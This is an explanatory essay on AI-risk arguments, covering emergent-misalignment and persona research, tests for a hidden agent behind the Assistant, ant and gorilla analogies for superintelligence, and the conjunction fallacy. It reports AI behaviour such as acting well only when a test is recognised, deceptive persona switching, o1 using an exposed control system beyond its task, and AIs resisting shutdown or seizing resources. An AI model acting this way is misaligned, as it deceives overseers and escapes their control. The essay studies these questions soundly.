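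To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into separate features. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most, then tested them by "steering", artificially strengthening or weakening them while the model writes. They named the most influential one the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In ordinary web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

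The misalignment was easy to reverse. A model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code gave bad answers only 0.1 percent of the time after training on 120 examples of secure code, and 0.5 percent of the time after training on correct health advice.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped where the Assistant lies among a model's other characters. They had three open models play 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost, and answer 240 questions under five instructions for each role. They averaged the internal activity for each role to place it on the map. The roles differed most along a line that ran from figures such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was 3 percent of the line's length from the consultants' end.

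This line existed before post-training. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the Assistant's end, the models more often completed "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant would. Post-training then held models in place only loosely. Prompts that assigned a harmful character got harmful answers 65 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the same kinds of question without a character.

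Lu and colleagues reduced those harmful answers by nearly 60 percent, without making the models less capable on their tests, by setting a minimum level of Assistant-like activity:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0).$$

Here $h$ is the model's activity at one layer, $v$ is the direction towards the Assistant (with length 1), and $\tau$ is the minimum activity in that direction. If the activity in that direction is 2 and the minimum is 5, the rule adds 3. If the activity is 6, the rule adds nothing.

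When researchers pushed models away from the Assistant, the models did not all turn into the same character. Qwen 3 became Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience, or an economist born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes made Llama 3.3 and Gemma 2 write theatrical, mystical prose. An "eldritch" character was near the end of the line farthest from the Assistant, but so were a hermit and a whale. This variety is what we should expect if a model is only a collection of masks. However, the researchers built their map from roles, so it might not show a mechanism that chose between characters without being one.

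### How deep post-training goes

The claim that post-training is shallow has a technical version, the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model gets its knowledge from pre-training, and post-training mainly teaches it which formats to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes this measurable using the length of the shortest program that gets a model to perform well at a task. With only pre-training, good performance was often possible but could require a program of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, less than a kilobyte was enough.

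This supports the view that post-training mostly makes existing abilities easier to reach. It doesn't show that the change is harmless or minor, because a very short instruction can have large effects. For example, replacing "win the game" with "lose the game" reverses the goal, even though both instructions are short and call on the same knowledge of chess.

Other findings suggest that post-training changes more than the surface. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes models that, after post-training, still represented the relevant information about a text but got worse at using it to answer a question. The change involved weights in the early layers, so it affected more than the wording of the answer. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), some post-trained models can recognise text they wrote, which base models cannot. So post-training can add something like a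 self, but the paper identifies that self with the Assistant, which is the mask in the drawing.

Harmful training may also damage the characters themselves. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5 while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19 percent of its answers before training on insecure code and in 73 percent afterward, so its characters had become cruder, and possibly nastier too. But the figure also rose to 48 percent after training on secure code, so more than half of the increase came from something other than the security flaws. General knowledge didn't fall detectably in any of the four models tested.

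It is unclear how much a model can learn from scratch during post-training. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled with unfamiliar ciphers and another in which small models seemed to acquire new skill at hard chess puzzles. They also cite a comparison in which under 1 percent of features were specific to the post-trained model. Some of these features concern refusals, so even a small share could matter a great deal.

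Much heavier training might change the Assistant character without putting anything behind the mask. In the forum discussion of *the persona selection model*, a commenter defended the account in "AI 2027", a scenario in which reinforcement learning gradually distorts the Assistant's values. For example, its idea of honesty might come to allow convenient turns of phrase. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that the persona selection model is roughly true now, but argues that no training text contains a real superintelligence, so the model would have to extrapolate how a superintelligent Claude would behave. A commenter replied that the character's motives would mostly persist as it grew more capable. If they did not, the danger would come from the character that developers had tried to make safe.

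### Why opposite sides cite the same results

People who disagree about the shoggoth can each explain emergent misalignment in their own terms. Believers can say that a few thousand bad answers were enough to make the mask slip, while sceptics can say that the model exchanged one human character for another, since someone who secretly adds flaws to other people's code probably has other vices too. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* gives a third description in its subtitle, that narrow training "erodes" safety alignment.

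The ease of changing a model's behaviour doesn't favour either side. If a model's good behaviour was only a mask because 6,000 examples turned it bad, then its bad behaviour was presumably only a mask too, because another 120 turned it good again.

A better test is whether a model without safety training shows the same bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues tried a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It gave some bad answers, including dangerous ones to vulnerable users, but it did not become broadly malicious until they trained it on bad advice. This is evidence against a malicious character hidden by safety training, but only partial evidence, because this version had still been trained as a helpful assistant. In separate reinforcement learning experiments, however, models without safety training became more misaligned than those with it.

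The kind of misbehavior a model shows is also evidence about whether anything stands behind the mask. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that strengthening single features in four open models could make up to 62 percent of answers misaligned. They traced the features to web documents about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding the relevant set of internal directions before any harmful training. An alien with inscrutable goals would have no obvious reason to talk like a villain in a web story. It could be playing one, but then its answers would show only that it can play a villain.

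One critic in the forum discussion thought supporters of the persona account would have treated any result as confirmation. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who don't know better, so if the models had stayed friendly, supporters could have said their account predicted that too. A co-author of the post replied that the flaws in the training data looked deliberate, and that what mattered was whether malice became more common.

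Both points can be correct. Suppose one programmer in 100 is malicious, and malicious programmers insert such a flaw half the time, while others do so 1 percent of the time. Seeing the flaw then raises the probability of malice from 1 percent to about 34 percent, which supports the author's point even though the programmer is still more likely to be innocent, as the critic can point out. The critic's request for advance predictions seems fair, since the result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. He conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away.

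### Looking for a hidden agent

The 2023 post called for evidence of a goal that a model pursues "across all the characters they play". Marks and colleagues give the example of an actor who makes Hamlet call for higher pay for actors. One such speech might be a quirk of the production, but if the actor's other characters also demanded higher pay, the audience would learn that the actor wanted it.

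Researchers could look for the same pattern in a model by giving it many unrelated characters and checking whether they all favour some outcome that none has a reason to want, especially when pursuing it makes the performance less convincing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable design, measuring a model's preferences among the same 500 tasks under 15 characters and its default. If the preferences change with the character, this suggests that the model is a set of characters. A preference that never changes could come from a hidden agent or from a habit that all the characters share, such as liking easy tasks.

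Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin to choose the model's task. Heads would mean solving a simple problem about dice, and tails would mean writing a program for poisoning a city's water. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The preference held across 50 versions of the test, while the base model was usually close to even.

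The model's preferences can affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. But these were the Assistant's preferences, so the effect is weak evidence for a shoggoth with different ones. Marks and colleagues note that a shoggoth could have absorbed the Assistant's preferences, or that the Assistant's traits could have leaked into other characters.

A router that switches between characters would be harder to detect. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, and it learns to switch to Bob when asked about them. The system misleads the user, but Bob isn't lying, because he doesn't know about the event, and Alice never answers. A detector trained to recognise lying characters might therefore miss the deception, and a commenter on the forum proposed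 testing this.

All these tests are less informative if the model suspects it is being tested. A hidden agent might, for example, misbehave in one case out of ten when it thought nobody was checking. If it never recognised a test, it would have about a one in 38,000 chance of passing 100 of them, so a clean record would be excellent evidence that no such agent existed. If it recognised 99 percent of tests and behaved well in those, it would have about a 90 percent chance of passing all 100, so a clean record would be almost no evidence against its existence.

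Finding that a model behaves differently during tests wouldn't settle whether a hidden agent stands behind the mask. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on documents stating that it added certain notes to its code only during evaluations. The model then added those notes when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. Training on the documents explains this behavior without any hidden agent. Human employees also behave differently during an inspection.

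Researchers can examine a model's internals instead of relying on its behavior. But Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers would tend to find familiar characters even in a model that also contained something else.

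## Ants, gorillas and the indifference of superintelligence

The ant and gorilla comparisons are both about how a stronger party treats a weaker one, with people in the place of the animals. They support different claims, though writers often conflate them. The ants illustrate how a much more capable being could do great harm without malice. The gorilla comparison is about how a species can lose control of its future to a more intelligent one, whether or not that turns out badly.

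### An anthill in the way of a dam

The best-known ant comparison comes from Stephen Hawking (2015), who answered Reddit users' questions in *Science AMA Series*. Tegmark (2015) reprinted the answers in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. Someone who taught AI asked how Hawking would describe his view to students who thought he believed in "evil AI". Hawking replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". A person in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, he wrote, but if there is an anthill in the region to be flooded, "too bad for the ants".

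Hawking said that a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and that people would be in trouble "if those goals aren't aligned with ours". He did not say how likely misaligned goals were.

In *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a talk at a TED conference the next June, Harris (2016) used a building as the example instead of a dam. According to the DigitalCast transcript, he said that people sometimes take pains not to harm ants, stepping over them on the pavement, but "annihilate them without a qualm" when ants seriously conflict with their goals. Elon Musk used a road as his example in a 2018 documentary.

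Harris also made the claim stronger, saying that "the slightest divergence" between a superintelligence's goals and ours could destroy us. The ant comparison doesn't support this, because people's goals are very different from ants' goals and most anthills still survive, though an anthill is in danger when someone wants to build on it.

### What happened to the gorillas

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and that our fate would come to depend on a machine superintelligence in the same way. He immediately added that people have one advantage: "we get to make the first move".

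The name came later, in April 2017, when Russell used "the gorilla problem" in *3 principles for creating safer AI* for the problem of creating something more intelligent than your own species, since the gorillas' ancestors had done so a few million years ago. He imagined the gorillas holding a meeting and concluding that it had been a terrible idea. He made the same joke in his slides for *AI: The Story So Far*, a talk at a MIRI event: "Are gorillas glad they created humans?" His tone was grimmer in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he wrote that gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow" (quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, 2024).

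Russell didn't think the gorilla comparison explained very much. He told the TED audience that the only answer to the gorilla problem as stated was to stop doing AI, which he wasn't willing to do. He then asked why better AI might be a catastrophe, and answered that we might give it a badly chosen objective, as King Midas did with his wish. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) leaves out the gorillas, and the worry is about "retaining power, forever, over entities that are far more powerful than ourselves". Russell traces this worry to Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that at some stage we should expect the machines to take control.

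The gorilla and ant metaphors differ most clearly if alignment goes well. An AI that cared about people would not harm them out of indifference, as people do when they flood an anthill, but it could still decide what happened to them. Many people care about gorillas and work hard to protect them, yet the gorillas have no say in it. To solve the gorilla problem, an AI would have to care about people and also leave decisions to them, which is roughly what Russell wants his uncertain machines to do.

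Later writers have changed the gorilla problem in small ways. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* applies the name to a narrower case, an AI that has a goal nearly everyone would oppose and resists being shut down. An editorial in Information Matters asks whether people can keep their "supremacy and autonomy". These are separate, since a small country may govern itself without having supremacy over a larger neighbor.

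The same editorial notes that a silverback can lift about 815 kilograms and a champion weightlifter 263, so strength can't be what put people in charge, but that doesn't mean intelligence alone did. In a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith called the argument from other species "suggestive, but far from airtight". He pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. A single person without tools or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Culture, technology and large groups may explain much of our power over other species. Carlsmith also noted that this is only modestly reassuring, because AI systems could form groups and use technology too.

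### The ant argument in steps

Hawking's example is short, but it takes several premises to get from it to a disaster for humanity:

1. The AI is so much more capable than people that they cannot stop it.
2. Its projects use up or ruin something that people need.
3. It gives no weight to what happens to people.
4. It gains nothing by sparing them.
5. Therefore it destroys them in the course of doing something else.

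Elsewhere in the session, Hawking said that an intelligence explosion might produce machines that exceed us by more than we exceed snails. Even if the gap is that large, the ant comparison makes people too passive. Ants do not notice that someone is planning a dam, but people would notice an AI's plans and might try to switch it off. That would give an AI with no feelings about them a reason to act against them, so an indifferent AI might behave much like a hostile one for as long as people could interfere with it. Carlsmith makes a related contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to stop anyone from cleaning it up.

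A biologist asked Hawking why an AI would compete for resources as living species do, since nobody had bred it to reproduce. Hawking agreed that a designed AI could in principle have any goals, but he invoked instrumental convergence, the idea that an extremely intelligent AI would probably seek more resources whatever its goals, which "can cause problems for humans whose resources get taken away".

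That makes some conflict likely, but it doesn't establish how much. A dam floods the anthills in one valley, and a great many ants survive elsewhere. The metaphor implies extinction only if the AI's projects expand until they cover everything. That is an assumption about maximizers, and the ant metaphor gives no evidence for it.

### Would it trade with us?

People who hope that a superintelligence would find it worthwhile to trade with humanity often hear the reply "we don't trade with ants". In January 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts wrote that she thought the usual explanation for this was broadly wrong, namely that ants have nothing we want and that if they did we could take it. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, mend cracks and chase off other insects, and we can't force them to do most of this work. Force only lets us kill them and take their dirt and crumbs.

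She estimated what ants would cost as cleaners. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms a day, or around $3 worth of sugar, so she guessed a wage of $5 a day. A colony of meat ants might strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot in three weeks, or about 70 grams a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on a small cafeteria's floor. Human cleaners cost about $35 an hour, so the ants would be cheaper if the sweeping took a person more than nine minutes.

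In Grace's view, the real obstacle is communication. People have no way to explain to ants which job needs doing or how much sugar it would earn them, and an ant may not remember a promise it made five minutes ago. An AI could talk to us, and it wouldn't need to share its most advanced ideas to make a deal, since even "go over there and we won't kill you" would be a useful deal to offer ants.

One of Grace's own examples complicates this. Farmers have used ants against pests since about the year 400, so people can benefit from ants by managing them, without any agreement. An AI might also find it easier to manage people than to bargain with them. Grace also conceded that an AI may eventually do everything people can do, whereas ants can still do many things we can't. In that case, we would have less to offer an AI than ants have to offer us.

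She did show that an enormous gap in power doesn't by itself make the weaker party useless, but that leaves open whether being useful is enough to save them.

### When seizing pays better than trading

Yudkowsky took up that question in a 2024 essay published by MIRI, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, a standard argument in economics, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia would work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

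So trade with Sylvania saves Freedonia one hour. Now suppose that Freedonia could take Sylvania's land instead. Using the land itself would save it $L$ hours each time, and seizing and holding it would cost $C$ hours. Freedonia does better by trading only if

$$1 > L - C.$$

| Sylvania's situation | Land saves Freedonia, $L$ | Cost of seizing it, $C$ | Net gain from seizing | Gain from trade | Better for Freedonia |
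|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor land, no army | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Trade |
| Good land, strong army | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 | Trade |
| Good land, weak army | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Seize |

Ricardo's law holds in every row, but it shows only that trade is better than no dealings at all, and Freedonia has another option. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the European settlement of the Americas, where the settlers could often gain more from the land than from trading with the people who lived on it.

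A widening gap in ability makes Sylvania's position worse. If Freedonia became a hundred times faster at both jobs, the same swap would save it 36 seconds. Freedonia would probably also get more out of the land and have less to fear from the army.

The weaker party can also be unable to support itself through trade, even if nobody steals from it. A horse that eats $10 of hay a day and does $4 of work is still useful, but nobody will feed it at a loss. Yudkowsky observes that Ricardo's law did not stop horses from being sent to the glue factory once there were cars. Trading with Grace's ants is worthwhile partly because they need so little to live, while people need farmland and sunlight that an AI may have other uses for.

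### The price of a little sunlight

The main target of Yudkowsky's essay was the claim that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Earth has a radius $R$ of about 6.4 million metres and is about 150 billion metres from the Sun, a distance $d$, so the share of sunlight that reaches it is

$$\left(\frac{R}{2d}\right)^2 \approx 4.5\times10^{-10}.$$

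Leaving a gap for Earth would reduce the AI's income by that fraction. Yudkowsky puts the businessman Bernard Arnault's wealth at $170 billion, and the same fraction of that is about $77. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he is rich. You also can't get it by selling him a biscuit, even one worth more than $77 to him, if he can buy the same biscuit elsewhere for less.

Yudkowsky limited his claim by noting that Arnault could spend $77 on anything "if he wanted to", and the argument depends almost entirely on that condition. An AI that wanted people to live would hardly need a large solar system to support them, because eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

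But if leaving the gap takes so little light, an AI that could use all of the Sun's output would leave it if it valued our survival at more than about one two-billionth of everything else it could do with the light. So the premise that it gives no weight to people has to be almost exactly true. Likewise, in the bottom row of the table, Freedonia would trade if its people were willing to give up more than an hour's work to keep their neighbours alive.

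There are two problems with relying on an AI to spare Earth. It would have to care about actual people living as they want to, not about something that only resembles them. Also, sparing Earth is a small sacrifice only for an AI that already has the Sun. An AI still confined to Earth would give up a much larger share of what it could get, and people could still get in its way.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that his argument also depends on at least one superintelligence wanting all the sunlight. As evidence that one would, he cites a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data. The program had failed to start, so o1 scanned the network, found a control system that the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new copy that returned the data. Yudkowsky argues that companies will keep training for this tenacity because it solves hard problems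 and makes money, and that even a lazy AI might build a successor that wasn't lazy.

Tenacity at a task doesn't fully support his argument. o1 went to great lengths to get the data, but its task ended there. An AI could be equally persistent about curing a disease and have no use for a second Sun's worth of power. The argument works better for a world with many powerful AIs, because only one of them needs a goal without a natural limit, as long as the others can't or won't restrain it.

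### Ants did not design people

Carlsmith thought another difference mattered more than his point about the mice. Chimpanzees "did nothing to intentionally steer" human evolution, while people will control many aspects of how they make intelligent machines. People also supply the text that language models learn from, and can test and retrain a system before giving it any power. This control is the first move that Bostrom had in mind.

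The difference mostly affects the premise that the AI is indifferent to people, since developers can at least try to give it a reason to care about them.

Carlsmith answers his own point in a footnote, where he says that whether the control will be adequate is a further question. Training selects for behaviour, and more than one goal can produce the same behaviour, as with the agent that learned to chase red objects. Carlsmith also finds the comparison between training and evolution "somewhat sobering" here. So the fact that people design AI weakens the inference from ants, but it can't replace evidence about what a particular system's training has produced.

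### Contempt, extinction and pets

Hawking's dam builder has no opinion of ants. In the version Grace was answering, the ants are too feeble and worthless to deal with, which is closer to contempt. If an AI held humans in contempt, they might hope to earn a better opinion, but an indifferent AI could think very highly of human music and still want the land.

Retellings also turned indifference into accident. The Independent's article about Hawking describes computers so competent that they "kill us by accident". In Hawking's analogy, the engineer could know about the anthill and flood it anyway. Calling the flooding an accident implies that the engineer didn't know the anthill was there, and that knowing would have saved the ants.

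The headline is cautious about extinction, which AI "could" bring about, but it says that humans "will be like ants" and leaves out Hawking's condition about goals. Musk used firmer wording in the 2018 documentary, quoted in Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'*. He said that if an AI has a goal and humanity is in the way, it "will destroy humanity as a matter of course". The "if" remains, but it is easy to miss. Musk was more careful in September 2020, when he called the anthill "a risk not a prediction" in a podcast interview with Kara Swisher. The New York Times (2020) released the podcast as *Elon Musk: 'A.I. Doesn't Need to Hate Us to Destroy Us'*, and the blog post *Elon Musk Podcast* transcribes the exchange.

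A researcher can take the worry seriously and still think disaster is unlikely. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent, and he raised it to more than 10 percent a year later.

The dates don't support reading the comparison with pets as a softened version of the ants. In June 2015, months before Hawking's answer, Fortune (2015) reported that Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak expected robots to treat people much as people treat dogs. Musk had recently said on a podcast that we would be "like a pet Labrador if we're lucky", according to the security company Sophos. A year later he said that people would end up like a house cat even in the "benign scenario", according to TheJournal.ie's *Tech billionaire believes robots will reduce us*. Swisher remembered Musk starting with house cats and later switching to anthills, so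 in his case the image became harsher.

The pet comparison fits the gorilla problem better than the ant argument. An owner usually cares about the dog, so the ant argument's premise of indifference doesn't hold, but the owner still decides where the dog lives and whether it has puppies. Musk treated this loss of control as the good outcome. Wozniak found the prospect comforting because he thought the machines would be so smart that "they'll know they have to keep nature", and people are part of nature. But people have long known that gorillas are part of nature, and gorillas are still endangered.

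## How added detail changes judgments of probability

An anthill in the path of a dam is easier to picture than the general claim it illustrates, that a superintelligence might harm people without malice. A story that is easy to picture can seem more likely, although each detail in a prediction gives it one more way to be wrong.

Compare "AI causes a catastrophe by 2040" with "AI causes a catastrophe by 2040 after taking over the electricity grid". Every future that fits the second description also fits the first, so the second cannot be more probable. For any two events,

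$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\times P(B\mid A)\le P(A),$$

where $P(B\mid A)$ is the probability of $B$ if $A$ happens. If a catastrophe has a probability of 10 percent and the grid plays a part in one catastrophe out of three, the detailed version has a probability of about 3 percent. Someone who judges it more probable than the simpler version commits the conjunction fallacy.

### Linda and the forecasters

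In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single and outspoken, and she had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85 percent chose the second. They argued that people judge how well each description fits Linda, and that she resembles a feminist bank teller more than a plain bank teller. When they described her only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the combination as less likely.

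People with professional knowledge also made the mistake. In another experiment, doctors ranked symptoms by how likely a woman with a blood clot in the lung was to have them. Partial paralysis is very unusual in such patients and shortness of breath is typical, yet doctors tended to rank the two together as more likely than paralysis alone. Across five problems of this kind, they broke the rule 91 percent of the time on average.

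A plausible cause, like a good fit, can make a more detailed event seem more likely. One group of students judged how likely it was that a businessman under investigation had killed an employee. Another group judged how likely it was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". On average, the second group ranked its version as more likely than the first group ranked the killing alone, although the second version excludes every other motive.

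The experiment closest to predictions about AI took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of a few high answers) were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. The estimate for the more detailed scenario was more than three times as high, even though that scenario included the suspension.

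No forecaster saw both questions, so none of them contradicted themselves. At least one group's estimate must be wrong, but the results don't show which. The story about Poland may have made a break in relations seem too likely. The first group may instead have guessed too low because they never thought of Poland, in which case the detail was a useful reminder. Neither event happened in 1983, but one year is too little evidence to tell a chance of one in 200 from one in 700.

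### Disputes over the wording

Some of the students might have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist", which would make their answer reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out in several ways. When a new group rated each statement separately on a nine-point scale, 82 percent still gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating. The figure fell to 57 percent when the simpler statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, and to 56 percent when students chose which statement to bet on. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating on the nine-point scale.

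Another test asked students to choose a bet, without mentioning probability. A die with four green faces and two red ones would be rolled 20 times, and students would win $25 if the sequence they picked appeared in the rolls. They could pick red-green-red-red-red or the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but it looks more like the output of a mostly green die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 percent chose the longer sequence.

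Other changes of wording made a much bigger difference. When students were asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25 percent did when the question was how many of 100 men belonged to each group. The psychologist Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of these supposed errors do not violate probability theory because, on one long-standing view, the theory applies to repeated events and not to a single case like Linda's. Part of the dispute is about the word "probable", which in ordinary speech can mean "plausible" or "well supported".

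These objections make the students look more sensible, but their answers are no safer to use. An expert who calls a story about AI probable, meaning that it is coherent, will still mislead a government deciding how much to spend on preventing the events it describes. The heart attack results suggest a partial remedy, which is to ask in how many of 100 possible futures the outline comes true, and in how many the whole story does.

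### Fear of the word "and"

Yudkowsky applied the result of the forecasting experiment to futurists in *Burdensome Details* (2007), an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He wanted people to feel each added detail as a burden on a prediction and to recoil from the word "and". In his example, someone describes a future war fought with nanotechnology, in which China refuses to follow an arms control agreement. Yudkowsky asks, "how do you know it will be China?" Evidence that such a war is possible supports the general scenario but not the detail about China, though a storyteller presents the two together.

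To track the burden of added detail, he measures the "absurdity" of a claim in bits, where each bit halves its probability. Suppose a politician has an even chance of cutting support to local governments (1 bit) and a one-in-16 chance of supporting unwed mothers (4 bits). If the two are independent, they total 5 bits, or one chance in 32. Someone who averages the bits instead gets 2.5, or about 18 percent, and so finds the pair more likely than the support for mothers alone. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, though, because an average can't be higher than both parts. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, about a runner's times, 48 percent of students ranked a combination above both of its parts.

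Yudkowsky thought the forecasters should have cut their estimates by a factor of at least four. Dividing the second group's 0.47 percent by about 3.4 would have matched the first group's 0.14 percent, but the two should match only if every break in relations would involve Poland. If half of them would, the first group's estimate implies 0.07 percent for the detailed story, about a seventh of the second group's estimate. There can be no standard discount, because some details are almost certain and others are wild guesses.

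Fiction makes this worse because a novelist has to choose specific details and can't say "I don't know". In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody of an adventure story in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 percent. He complains that people who mention *The Terminator* in discussions of AI don't believe the film, but treat it as a historical case, as if the war had happened on some other planet. He caught himself doing something similar when someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that the character didn't exist.

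Detail can also make people feel too safe. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, imagines someone who isn't worried about nanotechnological war because a UN commission will develop the technology first, stop it spreading until there is a defence, and keep that defence working indefinitely. If a reassurance depends on five conditions, each with an independent 90 percent chance of holding, there is only a 59 percent chance that all five hold. The same arithmetic applies to a plan for controlling AI if every safeguard in the plan has to work.

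Yudkowsky also pointed out that human extinction is a "disjunctive" event, meaning that any one of several causes would be enough. People tend to overestimate the chance that everything in a long list will happen and to underestimate the chance that at least one thing will. If seven independent events each have a 10 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 52 percent. But a list of causes is awkward to present as a prediction, so someone who wants an audience will usually choose one cause and tell a compelling story about it.

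### When the outline seems too unlikely

*Support Theory* (1994), by Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler, explains why listing the ways something could happen makes it seem more likely. It proposes that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If $s(A)$ is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind, the judged probability of $A$ rather than $B$ is

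$$P(A,B)=\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}.$$

Suppose that "death by accident" has a support of 2 and "death from natural causes" a support of 8, so people judge the chance of an accident to be 20 percent. If accidents are then divided into traffic accidents, drowning and "any other accident", with supports of 1.5, 0.5 and 1, their total support is 3. The judged chance rises to about 27 percent, although the event is the same. The theory calls this unpacking.

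Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found that doctors judged a group of diagnoses more likely when some of them were named. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 doctors at Stanford. Half estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50 percent on average. The other half saw a list that also named appendicitis and two more conditions, all of which "none of the above" had covered in the first list. They gave these three conditions and "none of the above" a combined 69 percent, and gave gastroenteritis 16 percent, compared with 31 percent in the first group.

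In a second experiment, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv considered a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, which ranged from dying in hospital to living more than ten years and together covered every possibility. The average estimates added up to 164 percent. With only two possibilities, dying in hospital or surviving the stay, the estimates of medical students in Toronto added up to 99 percent. So people seem to neglect alternatives that nobody has spelled out, rather than simply overrate whatever they are judging.

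Unpacking a category into examples can also make it seem less likely. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that listing typical examples made no difference in their experiments, while listing unusual ones lowered the judged probability. A phrase such as "asthma, flu or some other natural cause" may lead people to give too little thought to heart disease. By the same reasoning, a list of AI dangers that starts with the paperclip scenario could make the whole category seem less likely to someone who finds that scenario silly.

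Redelmeier and colleagues' advice to compare possibilities at the same level of detail is useful for arguments about AI. A vivid account of an AI takeover shouldn't be compared with the bare phrase "things go well", or a detailed plan for safe AI with "something goes wrong".

### Multiplying cautious steps

People who know that each added condition lowers a prediction's probability sometimes lower their estimates too far. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but the estimate from prediction markets was 74 percent.

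Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), used this case to describe three mistakes. The first is to forget that each stage's probability should assume the earlier stages succeeded. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, and even people who know this rarely adjust enough in advance. The second is to treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. The third is to favour moderate probabilities. If nobody is willing to give a stage 95 percent, a sceptic can make anything look improbable by listing more stages.

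The table shows how much depends on the figure for each part, assuming that the parts are independent.

| Argument | Chance of each part | Chance of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, all necessary | 80% | 11% |
| Ten steps, all necessary | 90% | 35% |
| Ten steps, all necessary | 95% | 60% |
| Five routes, any one sufficient | 10% | 41% |
| Five routes, any one sufficient | 5% | 23% |
| Five routes, any one sufficient | 2% | 10% |

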